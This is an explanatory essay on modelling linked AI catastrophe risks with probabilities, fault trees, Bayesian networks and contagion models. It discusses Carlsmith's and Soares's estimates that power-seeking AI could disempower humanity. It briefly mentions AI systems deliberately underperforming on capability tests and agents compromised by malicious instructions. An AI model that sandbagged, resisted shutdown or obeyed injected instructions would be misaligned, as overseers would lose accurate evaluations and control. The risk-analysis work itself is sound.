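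Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, give a similar warning about repeated attacks. A simple model might treat every attempt to get a fraudulent email past an AI detector as independent and equally likely to succeed. Real attackers use what they learn from their first hundred failures to design the next attempt, so the model would give later attempts too low a probability and underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds.

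A driver can also push two risks in opposite directions. Free publication of powerful AI models might help terrorists obtain them but also help outside researchers find their faults. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that publication has a 50% chance, and that it raises A from 2% to 8% and lowers B from 16% to 4%. The overall probabilities are still 5% and 10%, but the chance of both is only 0.32%, so the total risk is 14.68%, slightly higher than the 14.5% we would get by assuming independence.

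### When one catastrophe causes another

In another version of the example, there is no race, and the pandemic directly makes loss of control more likely, perhaps by keeping people who supervise AI systems away from work. The pandemic still has a probability of 5%. Loss of control has a probability of 10% without a pandemic and 30% with one.

Of the 500 futures with a pandemic, 150 now have a loss of control as well. Another 950 have a loss of control without a pandemic. B's overall probability is therefore 11%, and the chance of both is 1.5%, three times what it was under independence. Yet the chance of at least one catastrophe is 14.5%, the same as before:

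5% + 11% − 1.5% = 14.5%

The extra losses of control all happen in futures that already contain a pandemic, so they don't add to the number of futures with a catastrophe. The total would be 14.5% whether every pandemic led to a loss of control or every pandemic prevented one.

The total stays the same if each catastrophe can cause the other, since an uncontrolled AI system might also release a pathogen. As long as the two catastrophes start independently when neither causes the other, the chance that neither starts is 95% of 90%, or 85.5%, so the total chance of a catastrophe is again 14.5%.

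Harms that are not on the list, however, can raise the total risk by making a listed catastrophe more likely. Suppose a large cyberattack, too small to qualify as a catastrophe, has a 20% chance of happening and raises the probability of B from 10% to 30%. B's overall probability becomes 14%, and the extra cases may occur in futures with no other listed catastrophe. If B were the only entry on the list, the total risk would rise by the full four percentage points.

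The calculation also depends on what an expert means by a 10% chance of losing control. This could be the probability if there is no pandemic, as above, or the overall probability, which already includes losses of control that a pandemic helps to cause. If it is the overall probability, the total risk is only 13.5%, because a pandemic also occurs in 1.5 of the 10 percentage points. The probability of losing control if there is no pandemic would then be about 8.9%.

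An assessor who mistakes the expert's overall probability of B for the probability without a pandemic will count the pandemic's effect twice, and get 11% for B when the expert meant 10%. The error is small for one link but can recur many times in a long list. The assessor can avoid it by asking the expert whether the estimate includes cases that begin with another catastrophe.

### Adding up losses

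Total risk counts a future with two catastrophes once, however much worse it is than a future with one. *Expected loss* accounts for the difference because it averages the harm over all possible futures, weighting each by its probability.

Suppose the pandemic (A) causes 100 units of harm and the loss of control (B) causes 300. These weights are invented, and a real assessor would have to defend them, since they compare deaths with a permanent loss of control. The expected loss is 5% of 100, or 5 units, from A and 10% of 300, or 30 units, from B, for a total of 35.

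That sum holds for every row of the table above. If two catastrophes coincide more often, more futures contain 400 units of harm, but correspondingly more contain none. Expected losses can be added without assuming that the risks are independent, as Sienicki and Sienicki explain in their treatment of compound failure. The losses must be in the same unit and cover the same period, and no harm can be counted twice.

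An assessor must also account for the interaction when estimating each loss. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that causal links may change the losses, so figures from isolated studies can't simply be carried over. In the version where a pandemic makes loss of control more likely, B's probability is 11% and its expected loss is 33, for a total of 38. If a loss of control that followed a pandemic also caused a loss of 500 units instead of 300, B's expected loss would be 36 and the total 41. Two teams that each studied one catastrophe and ignored the other would still report expected losses of 5 and 30.

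So a causal link that leaves the total risk at 14.5% can raise the expected loss from 35 to 41. An assessor who looked only at total risk might conclude that the link didn't matter.

Links can also make the combined loss smaller than the sum. If each of two disasters would independently kill half the people in a city, together they would kill three quarters, because half of those the second would have killed would already be dead. The expected losses can still be added if the assessor counts only the additional deaths from the second disaster.

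In other cases, such as Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm", a combination does harm that none of its parts could do alone, so adding up separate assessments would miss it. For such cases, Sienicki and Sienicki suggest treating total loss as a function of all the disturbances, the dependencies between them and society's means of responding. This function can represent cascades and containment, but estimating it requires evidence about how the disturbances occur together, which is much harder to get than estimates for each disturbance separately.

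Even a correct expected loss gives little information about how likely the worst outcomes are. With the original weights and an expected loss of 35, the chance of losing the full 400 units could be anywhere from 0% to 5%. It is 0.5% under independence and 0.68% with the race. A government that could cope with either catastrophe alone, but would collapse under both, needs to know this chance as well as the expected loss.

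### When every step has to happen

The same rules apply when an assessor breaks a single catastrophe into steps. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* describes two simple structures. In a *conjunctive* model, a disaster happens only if several conditions all hold, so it can't be more likely than the least likely condition. In a *disjunctive* model, any one of several conditions is enough, so the disaster is at least as likely as the most likely condition.

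*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, presents a well-known conjunctive model. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or military strategy, and that make and carry out plans which take account of what power over people would allow them to do. Carlsmith argues that these systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 if six premises are all true.

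| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Probability that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
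| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the probabilities in the middle column gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, and he has always described such numbers as unstable.

Multiplying the probabilities in the middle column is correct however the premises depend on one another, because each probability already takes the earlier premises as true. Someone could mistakenly supply overall probabilities instead. A system can't do a trillion dollars of damage unless somebody can build it, so the overall probability of the fourth premise is much closer to the 13.5% in the last column than to 65%. Multiplying all the figures in the last column would give about 1 in 38,000.

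A milder form of this error is easy to make. Suppose a catastrophe requires three failures, each with an overall probability of 50%. If the failures were independent, the probability of all three would be 12.5%. But suppose they all depend on how competent governments and companies turn out to be. There is a 50% chance that these institutions are incompetent, in which case each failure has a probability of 90%. Otherwise, each has a probability of 10%. The overall probability of each failure is still 50%, but the probability of all three is now 36.5%.

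The correct probabilities to multiply in this invented case are 50%, 82% and 89%. After one failure, incompetence is the likely explanation, so the next step will probably fail too. Someone who gave each of the three steps a 50% chance of failing would understate the risk by almost a factor of three.

Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks Carlsmith's estimate has this problem. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Soares, 2021), he argues that people who break an event into n steps and try to look reasonably uncertain about each will tend to reach a probability of about 1 in 2ⁿ, which is roughly 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the method. He says that if the first few unlikely steps happen, whatever caused them will probably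 cause the rest, so the later probabilities should be much closer to 100%.

Soares's own attempt shows how hard it is to follow this advice. He assigned 85%, 95% and 95% to the premises in a three-premise version of the argument, which multiply to 77%. His quick estimates for all six premises multiplied to 69%. The two versions describe nearly the same event, and Soares took the lower answer as a sign that he had not fully allowed for the fallacy either.

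Carlsmith anticipated much of this in his report. He warns that people may struggle to imagine the earlier premises being true, and that their reluctance to give any premise a very high probability will lower the result further as premises are added. He therefore added the three-premise version himself, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also gives about 5%. He admits that this is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to keep his answers consistent.

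Carlsmith also has a good reply to the general complaint. Some events do require many separate things to happen. One of his examples is winning the lottery shortly before being struck by lightning while a shark attacks. Merging the steps would hide how unlikely that is. When a common factor links several premises, he would rather make that factor a separate premise. He doubts that one factor links all of his premises. For instance, how soon powerful AI arrives seems to have little to do with how hard it is to make safe.

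The question is easier to settle for particular steps than for the whole argument. Carlsmith gave the fifth premise only 40% partly because a trillion dollars of damage falls far short of disempowering humanity, and the world might respond in time. Soares thinks few AI systems could do that much damage without also being able to disempower humanity. He also expects governments to waste any warning, citing their response to Covid. Carlsmith replied that he had some sympathy with the point about capability and had been considering a stronger correlation between the two outcomes. A stronger correlation would raise the 40% without changing the other five probabilities.

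A conjunctive model can also underestimate risk because it leaves out some routes to the same disaster. Someone might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without any strong incentive. Carlsmith accepts that his premises exclude such cases and that his result is therefore a lower bound, even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI. He guessed that including them would add a percentage point or two. His model also excludes the misuse of AI systems that work as intended, so its result is not an estimate of the total risk from AI.

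### When any one failure is enough

*AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), which Soares posted under the name So8res, lists things that have to go right for humanity to survive the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the broad abilities of a human. Some concern the state of the world, such as whether a leading developer has enough time to make its system safe. Others concern technical research, where people must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. A third group concerns the developer itself, which must be able to tell a real solution from a false one and must not leak its technology.

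Survival requires all of these, so any single failure leads to ruin. Soares puts the probability of ruin within the lifetimes of people now alive above 90%, counting only ruin caused by AI systems with the wrong goals and excluding human misuse. He gives no probabilities for the separate items, so this figure is his overall judgement rather than a product of separate estimates.

Treating the failures as independent would make such a model too pessimistic. Suppose now that any one failure causes the catastrophe in the invented case with three failures of 50% each. If the failures were independent, the probability of catastrophe would be 87.5%. If all three depend on competence as before, it is 63.5%, because the failures cluster in the incompetent worlds and more of the other worlds have no failure. Positive dependence thus makes a catastrophe more likely when every failure is necessary and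 less likely when one is enough.

So8res raises this objection himself and agrees that the items are correlated and that humanity's chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. Adding problems to the list could never push that chance below the probability that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He remains pessimistic because he thinks humanity is very unlikely to become competent in time. His argument therefore depends much more on that judgement than on the length of the list.

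A disjunctive model of ruin can also omit things, usually in ways that make the risk look too high. Some of the listed requirements may not be necessary. For example, So8res notes that a very good technical solution might make up for a badly run developer. A commenter called titotal found a larger gap, which is that the list assumes, without stating it as a premise, that an early AI system with the wrong goals would defeat humanity. If the failures had a 90% chance of producing such a system, and the system had a 50% chance of winning, the risk would be 45%. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is so far from the limits of what is possible that the AI would be close to certain to win. He may be right, but that is a separate claim and needs its own probability.

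The same difficulty affects a smaller example in Soares's comments on Carlsmith. Soares supposes that humanity will survive to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy and the research culture is competent. Multiplying probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares does not endorse these numbers, but uses them to show that a cautious-looking breakdown can produce a high risk as easily as a low one. Carlsmith answered that humanity might well survive without all three conditions. If it had even a 30% chance of surviving when at least one condition failed, its overall chance would rise from 22.5% to about 46%.

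Most of the gap between the estimates comes from different beliefs about AI and about society's ability to respond, rather than from the choice between a conjunctive and a disjunctive model. Carlsmith's premises can also serve as a disjunctive model of survival, since humanity avoids the catastrophe he describes if any one of them is false. And when Soares put his own numbers into Carlsmith's conjunctive model, he got 69% or 77%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%. The breakdown still affects the result, because people see the steps when they choose their numbers. One way to check for this is to list what catastrophe requires and, separately, what survival requires, estimate the probability of each outcome, and see whether the two add up to 100%.

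### Both structures in one model

Real disasters seldom fit either structure exactly. In the general form given in the forum entry, a disaster happens if conditions C1 and C2 both hold, or if C3 does. Engineers represent such combinations with a *fault tree*, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to its causes. An "AND" gate marks causes that must occur together, and an "OR" gate marks causes that are each enough alone.

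Touzet and colleagues recommend fault trees for AI and sketch one for a disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. Its branches include convincing AI-generated fakes, human overseers who fail to detect them, delivery to persuadable voters and amplification by a platform's algorithms. Targeted delivery and amplification look like alternative ways of spreading the fakes, which suggests joining them with an OR gate. But neither would do much without fakes to spread, which suggests an AND gate between producing the fakes and spreading them.

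The 10% chance of losing control in the invented example could come from a tree with two branches:

- **Sudden loss of control.** Developers release a system that they can't control (20%), and nobody shuts it down in time (30% if they release it). Both steps are necessary, so the probability is 6%.
- **Gradual loss of control.** People hand over decisions to AI until they can't take them back. The probability is 5%.

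For the first branch, the assessor multiplies the probability of the first step by the probability of the second step given the first. Either branch is enough, so the assessor then adds the probabilities of the two branches and subtracts the chance that both occur. If that chance is 1%, the total is 6% + 5% − 1%, or 10%. Leaving out the gradual branch would give 6%. Assuming that the branches were independent would give 10.7%, because the overlap would then be only 0.3%.

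Fault trees also help an assessor find *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of failures that produce the unwanted event. The two in this tree are the release combined with the failed shutdown, and the gradual handover alone. A better shutdown procedure would block only the sudden route.

A single cause can affect several branches of the tree. A race between developers, for example, might make a careless release more likely, weaken the people responsible for shutdown and speed up the gradual handover. An assessor who estimated the race's effect on each branch separately, and then combined the branches as if they were independent, would repeat the errors described above. It is safer to calculate the whole tree once with the race and once without it, then average the two results, weighted by the probability of each case. Twelve shared causes would require 4,096 such calculations, which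 is one reason analysts use Bayesian networks, diagrams that record only the direct influences on each event.

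## Building a quantitative model of linked risks

A Bayesian network has a node for each event, an arrow for each direct influence, and a table of probabilities at each node. The invented example needs three nodes and two arrows:

**A** (pandemic) ← **R** (race) → **B** (loss of control)

No arrow points to R, so its table contains a single number, 50%. The table for A contains two, 8% with a race and 2% without, and the table for B contains 16% and 4%. These five numbers determine the probability of every combination. For example, the probability of a loss of control with no race and no pandemic is 50% × 98% × 4%, or 1.96%. Without the diagram, an assessor would need seven numbers, because three yes-or-no events have eight combinations, whose probabilities must add up to 100%. Five are enough here because the diagram has no arrow between A and B, which amounts to a claim that neither affects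 the other.

The tables also supply the arithmetic behind the earlier point that news of a pandemic raises the probability of a race from 50% to 80%. A pandemic with a race has a probability of 50% × 8%, or 4%, and a pandemic without one has a probability of 50% × 2%, or 1%, so four fifths of the futures with a pandemic contain a race. Averaging B over the two conditions with these new weights takes it from 10% to 13.6%:

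80% × 16% + 20% × 4% = 13.6%

An assessor who already knew about the race would put the probability of B at 16% with or without a pandemic, because they would learn nothing new from the pandemic.

Observing that an event did or didn't happen is different from causing or preventing it. If the period passes without a pandemic, a race looks slightly less likely, so the probability of B falls from 10% to 9.8%. But if a vaccine has made a pandemic impossible, the absence of one is no evidence about the race, and the probability of B stays at 10%.

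### Choosing scenarios and setting a baseline

A real model needs defensible numbers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) proposes six steps for getting them: choose scenarios, break each into parts, estimate the risk without AI, pick measures of AI capability, estimate how AI changes the risk, and combine the results. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies these steps to cyberattacks. A team led by the research organisation SaferAI published both papers in December 2025.

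The team defined a scenario by who attacks, whom they attack and how. Existing lists of attackers, targets and methods gave 560 combinations. The team removed near duplicates and unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, and favoured kinds of attack that were already common. With advice from four cybersecurity experts, they settled on nine scenarios.

| Scenario | Attacker's skill (1 = amateur, 5 = leading state) | Estimated harm with the AI of October 2025, compared with no AI |
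|---|---|---|
| Phishing and fraudulent business emails | 1 | Higher (the largest increase) |
| Data theft using purchased passwords | 2 | Higher |
| Theft of passwords for sale to other criminals | 2 | Higher |
| Flooding a service with traffic to shut it down | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against small companies | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against large companies | 3 | Lower |
| Sabotage of a small infrastructure site | 4 | Higher |
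| Sabotage of a large infrastructure site | 4 | Higher |
| Espionage against government and defence targets | 5 | Lower |

The researchers also kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the increase in seven of the nine does not indicate how many kinds of cyberattack AI makes worse.

For each scenario, they multiply four factors to get the expected damage in US dollars per year:

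number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

They break the probability of success down further, using a public catalogue of 14 hacking tactics called MITRE ATT&CK. An attack succeeds only if every tactic the scenario requires succeeds, so they join the tactics with an AND gate. They join alternative techniques within a tactic with an OR gate if the attacker can try them all, and with what they call a CHOICE gate if trying one rules out the others. For example, a spy might smuggle data out over the network or on an insider's USB stick, but would get only one try because a failed attempt would expose the operation. If the two techniques had independent chances of 30% and 20%, an OR gate would give 44%, while a CHOICE gate would give at most 30%.

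The baseline describes attackers who get no real help from AI. Murray and colleagues took its figures from incident reports, police and government agencies, and security companies, and at least one expert reviewed each model. Some figures are weak because victims often hide attacks and failed attempts rarely become public. To check that reviewers were paying attention, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three, which is mild evidence that reviewers would catch large errors, though the test involved only one reviewer.

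### Estimating what AI changes

Nobody has measured how much AI helps a ransomware gang, so the team used scores on two tests of hacking skill as indirect evidence. Cybench contains 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains 40 real software vulnerabilities that companies paid outsiders to find. The team took the state of the art in October 2025 to be Claude Sonnet 4.5's 55% on Cybench and OpenAI's Codex CLI's 12.5% on BountyBench.

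The researchers picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each test. They asked experts what value a factor would take if a given task were the hardest one the attackers' AI could solve. The answers link test scores to risk, so an analyst can enter a new system's score without repeating the survey. In the network, the score is a common parent of all the factors it influences, much as the race is a common parent of A and B.

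Estimating the values in such a model takes a lot of expert time. The model of ransomware against small companies has ten factors, so each expert had to make 50 estimates, with a range and reasons for each, and revise them after a group discussion. The team approached 43 specialists, and the nine who agreed to take part estimated only this scenario.

For the other eight, Murray and colleagues prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values. On the small-company scenario, which both the human and simulated experts estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences. In places, the increase in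 total harm calculated from the human experts' estimates was more than ten times the increase calculated from the simulated experts' estimates.

The results for eight scenarios therefore depend on estimators whose probabilities matched people's but whose quantities did not, and nobody knows whether the estimators or the people were closer to the truth. The phishing result is weaker still, because phishing relies on deceiving people, which neither test measures.

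### Sampling the model

Each expert gave a best guess and a range for every factor. To carry this uncertainty through to the result, the team used *Monte Carlo simulation*. In this method, a computer draws a value for each factor from its range and multiplies the values to get the harm. It repeats this many times, and the results form a distribution.

Each draw takes all its values from the same expert, because someone who expects AI to help attackers in one way often expects it to help in others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one expert thinks AI will double all four factors and another thinks it will change none. Half the draws then show a sixteenfold increase and half show no increase, for an average of 8.5 times the baseline. If the computer instead chose an expert afresh for each factor, it would treat the experts' views on different factors as independent. The average would then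 be only about 5 times the baseline, and the sixteenfold increase would appear in one draw out of sixteen.

Estimated harm was much higher still with a hypothetical AI system that could solve every task in the two tests than with the AI of October 2025. In almost every scenario, the estimates also became more spread out as capability rose. In the human experts' distribution, the average lay above the middle half of the results because a minority of very high values raised it. Murray and colleagues plot the increases as multiples of the baseline but call them illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

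The two decreases in the table need particular caution. In their written reasons, the simulated experts said that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. However, they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline did, which can lower an average all by itself. For quantities without a natural upper limit, the team calculates the average as

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

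Suppose the baseline damage from an attack is most likely $10 million but could be anywhere from $5 million to $60 million. The average is $17.5 million. If an estimator says AI raises the most likely damage to $11 million, with a range of $8 million to $14 million, the calculated average falls by more than a third, to $11 million, even though the estimator thinks AI makes a typical attack worse.

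The distributions also leave out the variation between ordinary years and disastrous ones, because they cover only the experts' uncertainty about average yearly harm. Murray and colleagues say that leaving it out probably underestimates risks with rare, extreme outcomes, and recommend modelling those risks separately. That recommendation applies to catastrophic risks, which are defined by their extreme outcomes.

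### Finding the inputs that matter

The team tested its models in two ways. One divided the change in harm among the four factors using *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. Because the factors multiply, each one's share depends on the logarithm of its increase. If AI made attackers four times as numerous and doubled their chance of success, harm would double three times, to eight times its original level. Two of those doublings come from the number of attackers, so it would get two thirds of the increase and success would get one third. These shares add up to 100% because the method splits the joint effect among the causes, unlike the attributable fractions used for disease, which credit all of it to each cause.

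No single factor was the main driver in all nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was not the main driver in any. The other test measured how much the distribution of total harm would change if one factor were known. All four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty.

A simpler test works for the invented example. The assessor raises and lowers each input by half, one at a time, and recalculates the total risk, which is 14.3% before any changes.

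| Input (invented figures) | Range tried | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a race | 25% to 75% | 10.1% to 18.5% |
| Probability of B with a race | 8% to 24% | 10.6% to 18.0% |
| Probability of A with a race | 4% to 12% | 12.6% to 16.0% |
| Probability of B without a race | 2% to 6% | 13.3% to 15.3% |
| Probability of A without a race | 1% to 3% | 13.8% to 14.8% |

The probability of a race matters more than any other input, even though a race is not one of the listed catastrophes. An assessor with time to research only one input should choose this one.

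Changing one input at a time misses errors that affect several inputs together. For example, Murray and colleagues point out that if testers fail to bring out an AI system's full abilities, or the system deliberately performs badly, every estimate that depends on its test scores will be too low. They expect a model that included this possibility to be more sensitive to it than to anything else.

### Why the nine scenarios have no total

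The team does not add up the expected losses from its nine scenarios. The sum would be valid in principle, because expected losses in the same unit can be added even when the risks are dependent. But the team had to narrow each scenario to make it precise enough to estimate, and the nine together cover only part of the harm from cyberattacks. A fuller total would need many more models.

The scenarios may also overlap. Thieves who steal passwords often sell them to ransomware gangs, and most of the damage comes later. Murray and colleagues included a rough estimate of that later damage in the password scenario, so anyone adding the ransomware scenarios to it would first have to check that no attack is counted twice. The researchers' networks represent links within each scenario but not between scenarios. They suggest feeding the output of one of the two kinds of model into the other, but leave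 this to future work.

Even within a scenario, the model omits some links. If AI made attacks more likely to succeed, more criminals would probably attempt them, but the team estimates the two factors separately, without modelling the connection. This tends to make the estimate of expected harm too low, because the futures with the most attackers would also have the highest success rates. The team also leaves out improvements in defence, and that omission would make the estimates too high.

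### Copulas and Markov models

A common parent works well when the assessor can name the shared cause. Otherwise, one option is a *copula*, a formula that combines separate probabilities into a joint one without changing them. For A at 5% and B at 10%, a copula could set the chance of both anywhere between 0% and 5%, depending on how strongly the assessor thinks they are correlated. Because a copula contains no causes, an assessor could use one to match the 0.68% chance of both in the invented example, but not to calculate what would happen if governments ended the race. Murray and colleagues considered copulas but chose common parents for simplicity.

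They also considered *Markov models*, which suit risks that change over time. These models describe the world as in one of several states and give the probability of moving from each state to another in the next period. For example, a country might be either healthy or weakened. Each year, a healthy country has a 10% chance of becoming weakened, and a weakened one has a 50% chance of recovering. In the long run, it is weakened a sixth of the time. If the chance of recovery falls to 20%, it is weakened a third of the time. If the yearly risk of catastrophe is 1% when the country is healthy and 5% when it is weakened, this slower recovery raises the average yearly risk from about 1.7% to 2.3%, even though no new threat has appeared.

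A small model like this could represent Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, in which the speed of recovery matters a great deal, but adding detail makes the model unmanageable. Twenty institutions, each either working or failed, have more than a million possible combined states, and most of the transitions between those states have never been observed, so there is little data for estimating their probabilities.

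### Failures that spread

Some harms spread from one organisation or AI system to the next. A model of this process can have a threshold, below which failures die out and above which they can reach a large part of the network.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, derive such a threshold for AI agents in finance. The authors work at the US Federal Reserve, and describe the monograph as preliminary and the views as their own. They imagine a large fleet of agents with random connections. One agent is compromised, perhaps by malicious instructions, and the problem passes along each connection with the same probability. The threshold depends on the *branching ratio*:

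β = average number of connections × probability of passing the problem along each one

Suppose a fleet has 10,000 agents with 10 connections each on average, and the probability of transmission is 8%. Then β is 0.8. Each compromised agent compromises 0.8 others on average, they compromise 0.64 more, and so on, for a total of about five agents. If the probability of transmission rises to 12%, β is 1.2 and a large outbreak becomes possible. The share of the fleet it reaches, S, is the positive solution of

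S = 1 − e^(−βS)

which is about 31%, or 3,100 agents. The chance that a randomly placed first failure grows into a large outbreak is also about 31%, and otherwise it dies out early. So a rise of four percentage points in transmission takes the fleet from a typical loss of a few agents to a substantial risk of losing thousands. An assessor who had only seen outbreaks below the threshold would have had little warning.

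Dividing the fleet into four isolated parts would limit an outbreak that starts in one place to about 8% of the agents. An attacker who could start outbreaks in all four parts might still reach 31%. Using different AI models could also help by making a flaw less likely to pass from one agent to another.

Nagaraj and Lee extend this to two channels of contagion, technical flaws and messages that persuade agents to misbehave. If an agent compromised through either channel can compromise others through both, and the two sets of connections are independent, the branching ratios add. If each channel has a ratio of 0.6, contagion would die out in either one alone, but the combined ratio is 1.2, so it can keep spreading. Teams that studied the channels separately could therefore both wrongly report that the fleet was safe.

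### Events that trigger more events

The contagion model gives the final size of an outbreak but not its timing. To model the timing, Nagaraj and Lee use a *self-exciting process*, or Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. Seismologists use similar models for earthquakes and their aftershocks.

The branching ratio is the average number of further events that each event directly triggers. Suppose two AI incidents a year happen spontaneously. If every incident, spontaneous or triggered, directly triggers 0.5 more on average, there will be an average of four a year in the long run, because 2 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 4. If the ratio is 0.9, there will be 20. At a ratio of 1 or more, the rate has no stable level.

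With several kinds of event, the assessor needs a table showing how many events of each kind are triggered, on average, by one event of each other kind. The process is stable if the table's *spectral radius*, a single number calculated from it, is below 1. For example, if each cyberattack triggers two disinformation campaigns on average and each campaign triggers 0.4 cyberattacks, one cyberattack leads to 0.8 further cyberattacks after one trip round the loop, and the process settles down. If each campaign triggered 0.6 cyberattacks, the figure would be 1.2, and the incidents would multiply. The same check can be applied to loops like the one Bales describes between disinformation and unemployment, provided somebody can estimate the numbers.

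Self-exciting models suit incidents that happen repeatedly, so they are little use for modeling a permanent loss of control, which can happen only once. They could still describe the smaller incidents that lead up to a catastrophe, and an assessor could then enter the resulting rate in a Bayesian network as a common driver.

Estimating the branching ratio is difficult because contagion can look like a shared cause. If fifty agents fail in the same week, the failure may have spread between them, or all fifty may run on the same flawed model. Nagaraj and Lee add a third possibility, that agents with different models copy one another more during a crisis. They say total failure counts cannot distinguish these explanations without strong assumptions. The distinction matters because cutting connections stops contagion but doesn't fix a flaw that every agent already has.

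A shared flaw also removes the protection that usually comes from spreading risk across many agents. Suppose a model used by the whole fleet has a 1% chance each year of a fault that costs 100 units per agent. The expected annual loss is 1 unit per agent, but the average loss in the worst 5% of years is 20 units per agent, however large the fleet. If the faults were independent, the average loss per agent in a very large fleet would stay close to 1 unit even in bad years.

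All the numbers in the monograph are illustrative. The monograph tests its formulas with simulations, which confirm the mathematics but provide no evidence about real fleets. It notes that there may have been no fleet-wide failures to learn from, or only one.

### What the models leave out

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, April 2026), a review, finds no scientific consensus on how to make models of AI risk comprehensive enough to capture the links between risks, especially with so little historical data. Two other open problems it lists are how to combine test results, usage data, incident reports and experiments in one model, and how to describe a set of interacting scenarios without reducing it to a misleading score. It also finds little research on whether the methods other industries use to aggregate risks work for advanced AI.

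Data are scarcest for joint events. In the invented example, the race raises the chance that both catastrophes happen from 0.5% to 0.68%, a difference of 18 periods in 10,000. Nobody could detect that difference from a single history in which neither catastrophe has happened. Any estimate of how strongly the catastrophes are linked has to rest on an argument about how the link works, or on smaller events that may not resemble them.

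A Bayesian network cannot represent feedback loops directly, because its arrows may not form a circle. With one node per event, it cannot show both that a pandemic makes loss of control more likely and that loss of control makes a pandemic more likely. An assessor can get round this by giving each event a separate node for each year, with arrows that point only forward in time. Three events over ten years would then need 30 nodes, as well as probabilities for how long each effect lasts. Murray and colleagues use a static network covering one year, and do not claim that their method applies to diffuse harms that build up over time, such as labour market disruption. Bales's polycrisis and Kasirzadeh's perfect storm consist largely of such harms.

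The tables also grow quickly. A yes-or-no event with two yes-or-no influences needs four conditional probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. No expert could carefully estimate that many. A common shortcut, the *noisy OR gate*, requires only one number for each influence, the probability that it would cause the event by itself. If two influences are present, and one would cause the event with a probability of 30% and the other with a probability of 20%, the probability of the event is 1 − (70% × 80%), or 44%. But this method assumes that the influences act independently, so it cannot represent two conditions that are harmless separately but disastrous together.

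A noisy OR gate normally includes a *leak*, the probability that the event happens through some route that isn't in the model. With a leak of 10%, the 44% would become 49.6%. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity, and acknowledge that they have not included every path. They also favoured scenarios with attacks that were already common. They defend this choice for a forecast of the next twelve months, when they expect wholly new kinds of attack to be a small part of the risk. The choice is harder to defend for a catastrophe that has never happened, because a missing scenario has a probability of zero in the model, however many samples are drawn.

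## Using and pooling expert estimates

Almost every number in a model of AI catastrophe is somebody's judgement, and informed people's judgements can differ by a factor of a hundred. An assessor who consults several experts has to combine their opinions about an event into one probability, and also combine the separate risks into a total. The order of these two steps can change the answer.

### Opinions first or risks first

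Suppose one expert gives the pandemic (A) and the loss of control (B) a probability of 2% each, and another gives them 20% each. Both think A and B are independent.

| Invented figures | A | B | Both | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic expert | 2% | 2% | 0.04% | 3.96% |
| Pessimistic expert | 20% | 20% | 4% | 36% |
| Combine each expert's risks, then average the experts | 11% | 11% | 2.02% | 19.98% |
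| Average the experts on each risk, then combine the risks | 11% | 11% | 1.21% | 20.79% |

The total risk hardly changes, but the chance of both catastrophes is two thirds higher if the assessor averages last.

The difference arises because disagreement between experts appears in the pooled figures as dependence between risks. If A happened, the assessor's confidence in the pessimist would rise from 50% to 91%. The assessor's probability for B would then rise from 11% to 18.4%, although neither expert thinks that A has any bearing on B. Uncertainty about which expert is right links the two risks here, as the race between developers did earlier. A government might make both catastrophes less likely by ending the race, but not by getting the experts to agree. An assessor who finds a correlation in pooled figures should therefore check whether it reflects a real link between the risks or only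 disagreement among the experts.

Whether to average the experts' estimates before or after combining the risks depends on why the experts disagree. If they disagree about something that affects both risks, such as how soon AI will far exceed human abilities, whoever is right about risk A is probably right about risk B. The assessor should then keep each expert's figures together and average last, as Murray and colleagues did when they drew all the values in a simulation from the same expert. If the disagreement about A concerns laboratory security and the disagreement about B concerns machine learning, the optimist could easily be right about one and wrong about the other. In that case, averaging the estimates for each risk first is more accurate.

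Expected loss avoids the problem. With the earlier weights of 100 units for A and 300 for B, it is 44 units in either order.

### Averaging probabilities or odds

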